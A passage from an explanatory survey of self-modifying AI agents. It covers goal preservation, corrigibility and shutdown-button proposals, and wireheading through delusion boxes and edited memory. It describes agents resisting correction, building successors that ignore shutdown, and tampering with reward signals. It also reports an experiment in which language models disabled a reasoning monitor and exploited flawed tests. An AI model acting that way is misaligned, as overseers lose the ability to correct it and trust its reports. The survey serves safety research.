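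The designers can get round this by adding an axiom about how probable the different environments are. Schmidhuber does this for the robot that searches for petrol, using the Speed Prior, which gives a low probability to environments that are hard to compute. With such an axiom, the greenhouse machine might prove that opening the vents early has higher expected utility, but that conclusion is only as reliable as the prior. A better theorem prover would find long proofs faster, but it could not supply a missing axiom.

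Schmidhuber also argues that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is much less convincing, because people constantly adopt improvements they have tested but not proved. Schmidhuber's own earlier programs did the same. His success-story algorithm lets a learner modify itself and periodically undoes changes that were not followed by faster reward. He reports that such learners solved a complex task in an environment much larger than most in the literature.

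Schmidhuber regards the lack of proof as a drawback of that method, but suggests that the method could serve as a Gödel machine's initial problem solver. A machine built this way could keep improving even if its proof searcher never proved a target theorem, but the optimality theorem would not apply to those improvements.

### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber wrote in 2011 that they knew of no earlier full implementation of the Gödel machine and were still building their own. They had made a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) and a programming language for it that lets running code inspect and change itself. The virtual machine was to run the problem solver, the proof searcher and a scheduler that divides time between them.

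They found that the original target theorem was awkward to implement. It adds up rewards over time steps, and it does not mention `switchprog` explicitly. They therefore rewrote it using continuations. A continuation is a representation of what a program is going to do next. If a program will run A and then run either C or D depending on the result of B, its continuation lists A first and leaves the choice between C and D open until B has run. The new target theorem compares two continuations:

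$$u_{\bar{s}}\big(s, \{\text{wait until } t;\ \mathit{switchprog}\}\big) \;>\; u_{\bar{s}}\big(s, \{\mathit{scheduler}\}\big)$$

Here $s$ is the state the machine expects to be in before time $t$, and $\bar{s}$ is the state of the machine doing the evaluating, which supplies the utility function. On the left, the machine waits until $t$ and then runs the rewrite. On the right, the scheduler continues as usual, including the search for other rewrites.

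A searcher can look for such a theorem in two ways. It can start with a candidate rewrite, such as a standard technique for making compiled code faster, and run both continuations on a copy of the machine's state until it has settled the inequality or time $t$ has passed. Or it can derive theorems from the axioms until one has the right form. Because the two approaches can also be combined, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber speak of a family of implementations.

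They also described a simpler method of self-inspection, using an interpreter written in the same language it interprets. The programming language Scheme is well suited to this because its programs have the same form as its data. If one such interpreter runs inside another, a program can inspect and change everything about how it runs, but very slowly. In the long run they wanted to use the processor's own machine code, which can already read and change itself because programs and data share the same memory. That would require axioms for the processor's whole instruction set.

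Their 2012 chapter, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, deals further with the theory of self-inspecting programs and with nested interpreters. In the book's *Introduction*, Wang and Goertzel describe the Gödel machine as a formal model that is theoretically optimal under certain assumptions.

Steunebrink described the software more fully in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. The system, called Sleight, translates Scheme programs into code for its virtual machine. Running code can read and change the virtual machine's internal records, including the values of all variables and the list of procedures in progress. Because the code is stored in variables, a program can access its full text while it runs. A program can break itself, but Steunebrink said it could not crash the virtual machine.

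Earlier languages of this kind worked, in theory, like an endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below it. To inspect the interpreter running it, a program would go up a floor. Steunebrink called Sleight's design a "reflective bungalow". It has only one interpreter and keeps a stack of saved interpreter states, called a metacontinuation. Sleight goes up a floor by taking a state off the stack and continuing from there, and goes down by putting the current state on the stack.

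Sleight also divides its work into very small blocks, and a program can begin to inspect itself between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, a program had about 50 million opportunities per second to do so. By default, Sleight interrupts a process while another part of the program inspects it, but a process can also inspect itself and observe the changes that the inspection causes.

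Steunebrink considered self-inspection at any time a solved problem, but he had not finished encoding Sleight's operational semantics, the exact rules for what each instruction does, in a program that Sleight could run. The searcher needs these rules as its hardware axioms to prove what a rewrite would do. He said the rules were extremely simple but theoretical hurdles might remain, including Löb's theorem. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers could reason about code that was running at the time and contained the prover itself.

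Michael Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, argues in a short note that the proof searcher is the crucial difficulty. He reasons that if a Gödel machine would solve general AI, building one must be at least as hard as solving general AI. His argument applies to a machine that finds valuable rewrites. A machine with a complete set of axioms and a slow proof searcher would be much easier to build, but it might never rewrite anything.

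Steunebrink was not very optimistic that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and simply wait. He thought developers might have to spend a lot of time interacting with such systems, test them occasionally, as schools test children, and correct them where necessary.

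## Will an agent that can rewrite its goals keep them, and will it accept correction?

Suppose someone offers to rewrite the greenhouse program so that it aims for a small fuel bill instead of a large harvest. The new version would heat less and harvest fewer tomatoes. The program has to judge the offer by its current goal, so it refuses. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions in this way. He called such a tendency a "drive", meaning that it will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it.

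Omohundro also discussed exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions. Even an ordinary system might accept a change in exchange for something that served its present goal, such as the grower's promise to plant twice as many tomatoes.

The argument depends on the agent foreseeing what its successor will do and judging this by its own present utility function. An agent that doesn't do both may behave very differently.

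### Modifying a policy or a utility function

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. In their model, every action has two parts:

$$a_t = (\breve{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$$

Here $\breve{a}_t$ is the agent's action in the world at step $t$, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that chooses its next action. If the agent picks its current policy again, it does not modify itself. In a second version of the model, the agent instead picks its next utility function $u_{t+1}$ and follows a policy that is optimal for that function.

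Ordinary learning doesn't count as modification here, because a policy already specifies how to respond to every possible history. A program that learns which temperature suits tomatoes may follow a single policy throughout.

Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time. If an agent with these powers refrains from harmful changes, so will one with fewer options. They also assume that utility and inputs depend only on the agent's actions and observations in the world, not on the modifications themselves. The agent is therefore not penalized for self-modification as such, and remains free to make its code faster.

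### Three ways to value a change

Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions, each of which assigns a number to an action $a_t$ taken after a history $h$. Here $h'$ is the history after the action and the next input, and $V$ is the value of everything that follows. The agent multiplies utility by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h a_t) = E\left[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\right]$$

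$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h a_t) = E\left[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h')\right]$$

$$\text{Realistic:}\quad Q_t^{\text{re}}(h a_t) = E\left[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}(h')\right]$$

A hedonistic agent evaluates each step by the utility function it will have after that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function for the whole future, but assumes that its present policy $\pi$ will keep choosing the actions, whatever policy it installs. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function for the whole future, but takes into account that the policy it installs, $\pi_{t+1}$, will choose the next action.

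Suppose the greenhouse program faces two cold evenings. Heating has a utility of 0.8 and leaving the heater off has a utility of 0.3. On the first evening the program heats, and it can also replace its utility function $u$ with a function $u'$ that gives 1 to every history. A successor with $u'$ is indifferent between actions, so suppose it takes the first action on its list, which is to leave the heater off. The discount factor is 0.9, and the program makes no change on the second evening.

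| Value function | Keep $u$ | Install $u'$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.90 | Install $u'$ |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.07 | Keep $u$ |

The hedonistic program installs $u'$ and lets the plants freeze. Everitt and colleagues prove that for any hedonistic agent, a policy of always installing such a function is optimal. In their example, an agent that is supposed to win at chess types its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 permanently by typing a command, after which winning no longer affects its utility. Foresight alone would not prevent this. Even if the hedonistic program knew that its successor would leave the heater off, the value of installing $u'$ would still be 1.90, because $u'$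 also gives 1 to a frozen greenhouse. In the worst case, such an agent would pursue only its own survival, and people might find it hard to stop.

The ignorant program has no reason to install $u'$ or to avoid it, so it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues point out that agents designed as if they stood outside their environment are typically ignorant. This is a version of the anvil problem in which the damage is a changed goal.

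Only the realistic program reasons as Omohundro described. A Gödel machine judges a change of goal in the same way.

### The theorem for realistic agents

Suppose that an agent starts with a policy $\pi_1$ that is optimal by the realistic value function. Everitt and colleagues prove that at every later step $t$,

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h))$$

for every history $h$ that the agent's own choices can lead to. By the original utility function, the action that the current policy picks is exactly as good as the one that the initial policy would have picked. The agent may have rewritten itself many times by then, but none of the rewrites has done any harm.

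The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a policy that would do worse than $\pi_1$ after some possible input. The agent's beliefs give every possible input a positive probability, so this policy has a lower expected utility than keeping $\pi_1$. An optimal agent therefore won't install it.

The guarantee covers only the path the agent actually follows. Suppose the greenhouse program never opens the vents at midnight. It may install a successor that would heat to 104 degrees after a midnight opening, because it calculates that such an opening can never happen. If a faulty motor opened the vents at midnight, the theorem would not rule out this overheating.

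Bill Hibbard's *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012) had proved a weaker result, which Everitt and colleagues describe as showing that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. But this is also true of the ignorant program in the table, for which keeping $u$ and installing $u'$ are both optimal because both are worth 1.52, the maximum. Hibbard avoided this problem by assuming that an agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains. The newer theorem doesn't need this assumption, because it shows that *every* optimal policy of a realistic agent is harmless on the path it follows.

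### Agents that are slightly irrational

The theorem assumes that the agent always chooses perfectly, which no real agent does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated the most utility an agent can lose from each of four slight imperfections. The last column below uses a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. Utility is at most 1 per step, so an agent with this discount factor can collect at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

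| Imperfection | Largest possible loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its choice at the start is worth up to $\varepsilon$ less than the best one | $\min\left(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\ 1/(1-\gamma)\right)$ at step $t$ | 0.01 at step 1, 1.94 at step 51, all 10 from step 67 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ per step | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 |
| The probabilities it gives to the next input are wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ | $2/(1-\gamma) - 2/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ | 1.65 |
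| It discounts the future too steeply | About $(2\gamma_*^{k}-1)/(1-\gamma_*)$ | About 87 out of 100, if the right discount factor is 0.99 |

In the last row, $\gamma_*$ is the right discount factor, and $k$ is the number of steps the agent's own discounting takes to halve a reward's value.

Only the loss from imperfect choices grows with time, because a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1.94 at step 51 counts for 0.01, which is within the agent's allowed error. The agent may therefore install a successor that works well for fifty steps and badly afterwards. Tětek and colleagues show that some agents come close to this worst case. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the bound is also zero, which recovers the theorem of Everitt and colleagues.

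The other three losses are no larger for agents that can modify themselves than for agents that can't. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs still makes the best choice according to those beliefs, and it uses them to reject rewrites that would make it worse. These losses can still be large, as the last row shows.

I think the growing loss is more a warning about discounting than a forecast. If the designers care less about later years, the agent has lost at most 0.01 by their own standard. The result is worrying if they care about the distant future and introduced discounting only to make planning feasible. Tětek and colleagues also stress that these are worst cases, and that agents with the same small errors may do better.

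### What a rewrite does, and what a goal refers to

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows which successor each action will install. In practice, as explained earlier, the full text of a rewrite may not be enough to tell how the successor will behave. Suppose the greenhouse program finds a patch that would raise the second evening's utility from 0.8 to 0.85 if it works as described, but would leave the heater off, for a utility of 0.3, if it corrupts the goal. If $p$ is the program's probability for corruption, the patch is worth installing when

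$$0.85(1-p) + 0.3p > 0.8,$$

which means when $p$ is below about 9%. A realistic agent will therefore gamble with its own goal if the odds look good enough. If it loses, its successor may have no reason to undo the change. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that have to learn what their modifications do an important next step for the theory.

The theorem also assumes that the present utility function can evaluate every future. This is true in the theorem's model, where utility depends only on the record of actions and inputs. But designers usually want something in the world, such as tomatoes. Suppose the program's utility function adds up the weights of all the objects that its model of the greenhouse labels "tomato". Later the program adopts a more accurate model, which describes flows of water, sugar and heat and has no objects labeled "tomato". It then has to translate its goal into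 the new terms. Two translations may assign the same value to every past harvest but different values to a new hybrid fruit. The program can't use its present utility function to choose between them, because that is the function it needs to translate. It could keep its original formula intact and still pursue something its designers never intended.

### A protected goal is hard to correct

Like the Gödel machine, a realistic agent protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. In the earlier example, draining the village well added 50 kilograms to the tomato harvest. If the engineers want to add the well to the utility function, the agent judges the change by its current function, under which it is a loss of 50 kilograms. The agent would therefore sacrifice up to 50 kilograms of tomatoes to stop them.

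Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, along with two related problems. Designers may want an agent to learn its goal from people by updating its utility function, but a realistic agent would have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Designers may also make an agent try unpromising actions now and then, so that it doesn't keep a mistaken view of the world. These experiments usually lower expected utility, so the agent may rewrite itself to stop doing them.

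Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They concentrated on a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and asked for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
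4. It builds successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalised for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button would still have a reason to mislead its programmers, so it would search for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. Making the agent uncertain about its goal would give it something to learn from the people who want to stop it, but may not make it accept correction. If the programmers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and left it to find out what satisfies them, it might experiment on people with opiates and stimulants, and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

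### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

An agent that gets less utility from shutting down than from carrying on has a reason to guard its shutdown button, while one that gets more has a reason to provoke people into pressing it. Utility indifference is an attempt to remove both incentives by making the two utilities equal. Armstrong (2010) introduced the idea in *Utility indifference* with the example of a guard who has a finger on a detonator that would destroy a misbehaving AI. The AI would normally try to take control of the detonator, but not if it were indifferent to the explosion.

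In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action $a_1$, sees whether anyone presses the button, and then acts again. Its utility is $U_N$, the normal goal, if nobody presses. If somebody does, it is $U_S + f(a_1)$, where $U_S$ rewards shutting down and

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a_1].$$

The correction $f$ makes up for whatever the agent loses by being shut down. Because $f$ doesn't depend on the agent's second action, the agent still prefers to shut down once somebody presses the button. Before the press, the agent will not give up any normal utility to change the chance of it happening.

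But the agent now behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads to strange gambles. Suppose its normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so $E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}]$ rises to 10, and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which critics say amounts to "managing the news", and suggest that calculating the expectation differently might fix the problem.

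They consider the failure to pass shutdown behaviour on to successors harder to fix. Suppose the greenhouse program is writing new software to control the irrigation pumps. It can write one version that obeys shutdown commands or a slightly more productive one that ignores them:

| Pump software | $U_N$ if nobody presses | $U_S$ if somebody presses | $f$ | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
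| Obeys shutdown | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Ignores shutdown | 10.1 | −100 | 110.1 | 10.1 |

The program chooses the software that ignores shutdown, because $f$ cancels the penalty of 100 and leaves the gain of 0.1. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, such an agent will not accept even the smallest loss to keep its successors, or its own rewritten code, responsive to the button. Another version of utility indifference, by Armstrong, avoids this failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs.

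The requirement to build obedient successors also conflicts with the requirement to pursue the normal goal, unless someone specifies how much effort the agent should put into obedience. Soares and colleagues warn against leaving that effort unlimited, since an agent might then use all its resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

The most complete recent proposal I know of is by Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, who gives a recipe for turning almost any goal into one that accepts correction through channels the designers have chosen. First, the agent gets the option of refusing any update at no cost. Each ordinary action $a$ then comes in two versions, $a_0$, which refuses updates, and $a_1$, which accepts them. The new reward in state $s$ is

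$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot [i = 1].$$

Here $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it took the action, refused any update and kept that goal. The last term adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting updates. The agent maximises only this immediate reward, which already includes a forecast of long-run reward, so it gains nothing by preserving itself to collect more later.

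Suppose the greenhouse engineers can send updates over a telephone line, and cutting the line would take some of the program's time. With invented figures and a bonus of 0.1, the options compare as follows:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Work normally, accept updates | 6 | 10.1 |
| Cut the line first, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
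| Cut the line first, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the program refuses updates, and if it couldn't refuse them, it would cut the line. The transformed goal makes cutting the line a waste of effort, because the reward is already calculated as if no update will take effect. The program works normally and accepts updates to get the bonus.

Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't value the agent having particular goals. Until the first update request, the agent also does as well as it would have under the original goal, provided the effects of its actions don't depend on its goal. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so rewriting its goal would come too late to increase the reward, and it lacks the incentive that makes the hedonistic agent fail.

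To cover successors, Hudson adds a penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible, large enough to outweigh every possible gain. The theorem assumes a known set of actions that create such agents. Hudson suggests that designers might approximate this set in practice by actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. But an agent that can write arbitrary code can create a successor in many other ways, and recognising an incorrigible one is the same difficulty that self-modification raised. I think Hudson's method is much stronger for one agent than for a line of successors.

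Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected this plan. When instructed to pass the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of cases. With the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1%. They still exploited the tests about as often, roughly nine times in ten, because the transformation doesn't change the underlying goal. The experiment used only prompts, and Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to have a more robust effect.

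The proposal has other limits. An agent may do serious damage before anyone requests an update, or unintentionally block an update while doing something else. The transformed goal does not discourage an agent from preventing updates if doing so has no downside for the agent, so designers have to give interference at least a slight downside. Whoever controls the update channel can also replace a good goal with a bad one.

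### Inheritance by stipulation

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the agent's single goal with five, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. Successors are corrigible because Nayebi defines the act of creating them so that they inherit all five values. Designers could reasonably enforce this rule, but defining it does not show that an agent free to rewrite its own code would follow it.

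Nayebi's theorem for agents that act over many steps also has a very narrow range. It requires three safety margins, each of which must exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times (\text{the sum of the five weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its maximum utility}).$$

The smallest margin can't be larger than the fourth weight. Since the weights are in descending order, their sum is more than four times the fourth weight. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1$, which requires a discount factor $\gamma$ below $1/9$. An agent that values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now can hardly plan.

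### Narrower aims and a more hopeful view

Some researchers have set aside the problem of successors. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires only that an agent shut down on request and not try to prevent such requests, in circumstances the designers specify. It drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because an agent should perhaps encourage people to stop it if it is about to cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent has no preference between a shorter and a longer run of activity, so it has no reason to give anything up for a longer one. Hudson objects that this can make an agent less effective, and that the agent would treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

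*The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem, but it also reports a more hopeful argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He thinks an agent that starts out roughly corrigible may tend to become more so. Training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly produce such an agent. If he is right, designers would not need a perfect formula at the start, and errors might shrink from one successor to the next. The argument depends on deference learned in training carrying over to situations unlike those in training, and no existing result shows whether it would.

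## Will such an agent tamper with its reward, its senses or its memory?

The greenhouse program cannot observe the harvest directly. It relies on a figure that the grower types in, thermometer readings and a stored record of both. If it can change these signals, it can score well by its own formula while the plants die. Unlike the hedonistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described, which swaps its utility function for an easier one, an agent that tampers with its signals keeps its goal but corrupts the evidence of whether it has met that goal.

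Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s on rats that could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their brains. Muehlhauser and Hibbard recount that the rats kept pressing the lever, even instead of eating. How an agent can wirehead depends on which of its own parts it can affect. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI, which can affect none of its parts, and identifies ways that agents partly embedded in their world can wirehead.

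### A device for rewriting one's own inputs

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put a "delusion box" between an AIXI-like agent and the rest of its world. Each action then has two parts:

$$a_t = \langle d_t,\, a^e_t \rangle, \qquad o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The second part, $a^e_t$, acts on the world, which returns the true input $o^e_t$. The first part, $d_t$, is a program that the box runs on that input, and the agent receives only the result $o_t$. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. In the greenhouse, the box could be a script that replaces every harvest figure with the maximum before it reaches the program's memory. The agent doesn't initially know about the box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider the box likely.

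They compared four agents that plan in the same way and differ only in what they count as utility and when they count it:

| Agent | What it counts as utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each input | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Inputs that show the goal achieved, worth half as much for each step of delay | Shows itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Each input that it predicts correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
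| Knowledge-seeking | Having ruled out as many environments as possible by a set future time | Avoids constant use |

For the reward-seeking agent, let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

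$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With an average reward of 0.5, this happens once the agent is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because the value of reaching its goal halves with each step it takes. Suppose the goal is a ripe tomato, which takes ten steps to grow, while a single faked camera image would satisfy the formula. The real tomato is worth $2^{-10}$ and the faked image at least $P \cdot 2^{-1}$, so the agent fakes the image if $P$ exceeds $1/512$.

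The prediction-seeking agent can program the box to output endless zeros and then never make another error. The knowledge-seeking agent instead prefers observations that rule out environments, because its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of all environments that still fit the history $h$. Suppose the environments that contain a box have a total weight of $1/8$, and the true one has a weight of $1/1{,}000$. If the agent only watched the output of its own program, it would learn nothing about the world beyond the box, and $\rho(h)$ would never fall below $1/8$. The agent can push $\rho(h)$ down towards $1/1{,}000$ by looking at the world.

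Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments that, as Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions*, are not complete proofs. The arguments are still convincing because they use little more than the definitions of the four agents. Ring and Orseau note that proof-based rewriting, as in a Gödel machine, would not prevent an agent from using the box, since using it does increase utility as the formula defines it.

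They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, because it behaves as designed. That is a weak recommendation, since a greenhouse program designed only to seek knowledge might freeze half the plants to find out what happened, and its utility function would not penalize the loss.

### When the environment can change the agent's code

An agent that faces no danger could use a delusion box forever. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and write the agent's code, so the agent can effectively die. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

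In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent behaves like this survival agent. Suppose the only program that could replace its code is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box's output to 0. The reward is then 1 as long as the original code runs and 0 forever after it is replaced. Reward and survival coincide at every step, so the same policy is best for both. The agent can fake the reward and leave the rest of its input intact, so it can still watch for threats, such as a grower who wants to repair the script.

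The two agents are equivalent only if the simpleton is the only alternative. If someone offered a faster version of the program that also kept the reward at 1, the reward-seeking agent would have no reason to refuse it, but the survival agent would refuse.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because they have to replace what they see of the world to satisfy their formulas, and then they can't see danger coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since a simpleton learns little, but survival alone doesn't satisfy its formula.

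Avoiding modification can also stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent eventually stops taking that action permanently, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless.

*Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, a companion paper from the same year, gave the environment read-only access to the agent's code. The environment can't change the code, but it can still give the agent a reason to do so. In the *Simpleton Gambit*, a thought experiment described on LessWrong, the environment offers an agent an extremely high reward for turning itself into a simpleton that can only take some default action. A reward-seeking agent accepts if it believes the offer, and ends up with very little if the offer was false. A goal-seeking agent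 also accepts if it believes that becoming a simpleton will achieve its goal sooner. Even a knowledge-seeking agent accepts if it believes the environment would reveal more to a simpleton than the agent could otherwise discover. The survival agent refuses, however large the reward.

### A memory that the environment can edit

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) considered an agent whose memory, but not its code, can be rewritten by the environment. Such an agent can detect some forgeries by checking whether it would have taken the actions in its record. For example, if the record shows that the greenhouse program opened the vents on a morning when its policy would have ordered heat, the record is false.

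But the environment can forge the record and still pass this check any number of times. Suppose it lets the record grow by ten steps, deletes the last five, and changes the last observation that remains. The agent did choose every action left in the record, so it finds nothing wrong. If the environment keeps repeating this, then after 1,000 steps the agent remembers only 500 and has missed 100 forgeries.

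A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, so the environment would have to invent a record of the right length, which requires predicting what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that this is possible for prediction-seeking and reward-seeking agents, because in some environments their behaviour eventually becomes regular enough for a program to reproduce. The environment can then switch such an agent between two invented pasts forever. The knowledge-seeking agent's actions are too unpredictable for this, so it can be fooled only finitely many times. Orseau and Ring admit a gap in this argument, because the environment might transform the existing record instead of predicting actions. Encryption does not solve the problem in general, since an agent may be unable to control how the environment stores its memory.

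Editable memory also gives randomness a value that it doesn't have for AIXI. Consider an environment with two possible actions that works as follows:

1. After the first step, it sets the agent's memory to a fixed state $m_0$, with a reward of 0.
2. It notes which action the agent takes on the second step, and resets the memory to $m_0$.
3. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the other action. Whenever the agent repeats the noted action, it gives 0 and resets the memory to $m_0$.

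A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it repeats the noted action forever and never gets a reward. Unlimited intelligence doesn't help, because the agent can't remember that its last attempt failed. An agent that tosses a coin earns an average reward of one half. A program that calculates pseudorandom choices from a stored number would fail too if the reset restored that number.

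An agent that knew about these risks would have to work out which environments could have produced its present memory, without knowing how much time had passed. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose giving a memory state $m$ the probability

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m}\gamma_t$$

where $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, $q_t$ is the memory state it produces at step $t$, and $\gamma_t$ is a weight for that step. The weights add up to $\Gamma$ and have to shrink with time, because equal weights on infinitely many steps would have no finite sum. An environment that always produces $m$ contributes its full weight $w_q$. One that produces $m$ only once, at step $T$, contributes $w_q\gamma_T/\Gamma$.

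The calculation becomes circular for an agent that acts, because its present choice depends on its past actions, which it has to reconstruct by simulating itself in every past state it might have been in. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by averaging over all possible sequences of actions, but they suspect there may be no uniquely right way to assign the probabilities used in the average.

### Utility that refers to a model of the world

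Hibbard proposes to solve the delusion box problem by defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its inputs. The greenhouse program would use its readings to build a model of the plants and then count the tomatoes in the model. It would predict that switching on the box would change the readings but add no tomatoes, so it would have no reason to do so.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard add that the agent needs some prior knowledge of its environment. This is a demanding condition, since the program must already have a good model when it evaluates the switch. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true, but simple failures are often easy to notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong model may tamper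 with its sensors while every reading looks fine.

### Hibbard's self-modelling agent

The formulas behind these agents also assume that an agent can work out what it will do later. A real agent can't do this for a more powerful version of itself, because it would need that version's extra computing power to make the prediction. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard (2014) proposed an agent that learns from its past how well it tends to do, so it doesn't have to make assumptions about its own future form.

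Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, sets out the method. At step $t$, the agent looks back at each earlier step $i$ and calculates how well things went from then on:

$$ov_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

Here $u(h_j)$ is the utility of the history up to step $j$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The denominator scales the sum up as if the same steps repeated forever. Hibbard also rounds the result to one of a finite set of numbers. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the greenhouse program had utilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 on the last three days. The sum for the first of these days is $0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1$, and dividing by $1 - 0.5^3$ gives about 1.14.

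The agent adds these numbers to its observations, which gives an expanded history $h'_t$. It then looks for the program that best explains everything in that history, with the usual preference for short programs:

$$\lambda(h'_t) = \arg\max_q\; P(h'_t \mid q)\,2^{-|q|}$$

Because the history now contains the agent's own past values, the winning program models both the world and the agent. The agent uses it to predict the value that would follow each possible action $a$, and takes the action with the highest prediction:

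$$v(h_t a) = \sum_r r \cdot P\big(ov_t(t+1) = r \mid h'_t a\big)$$

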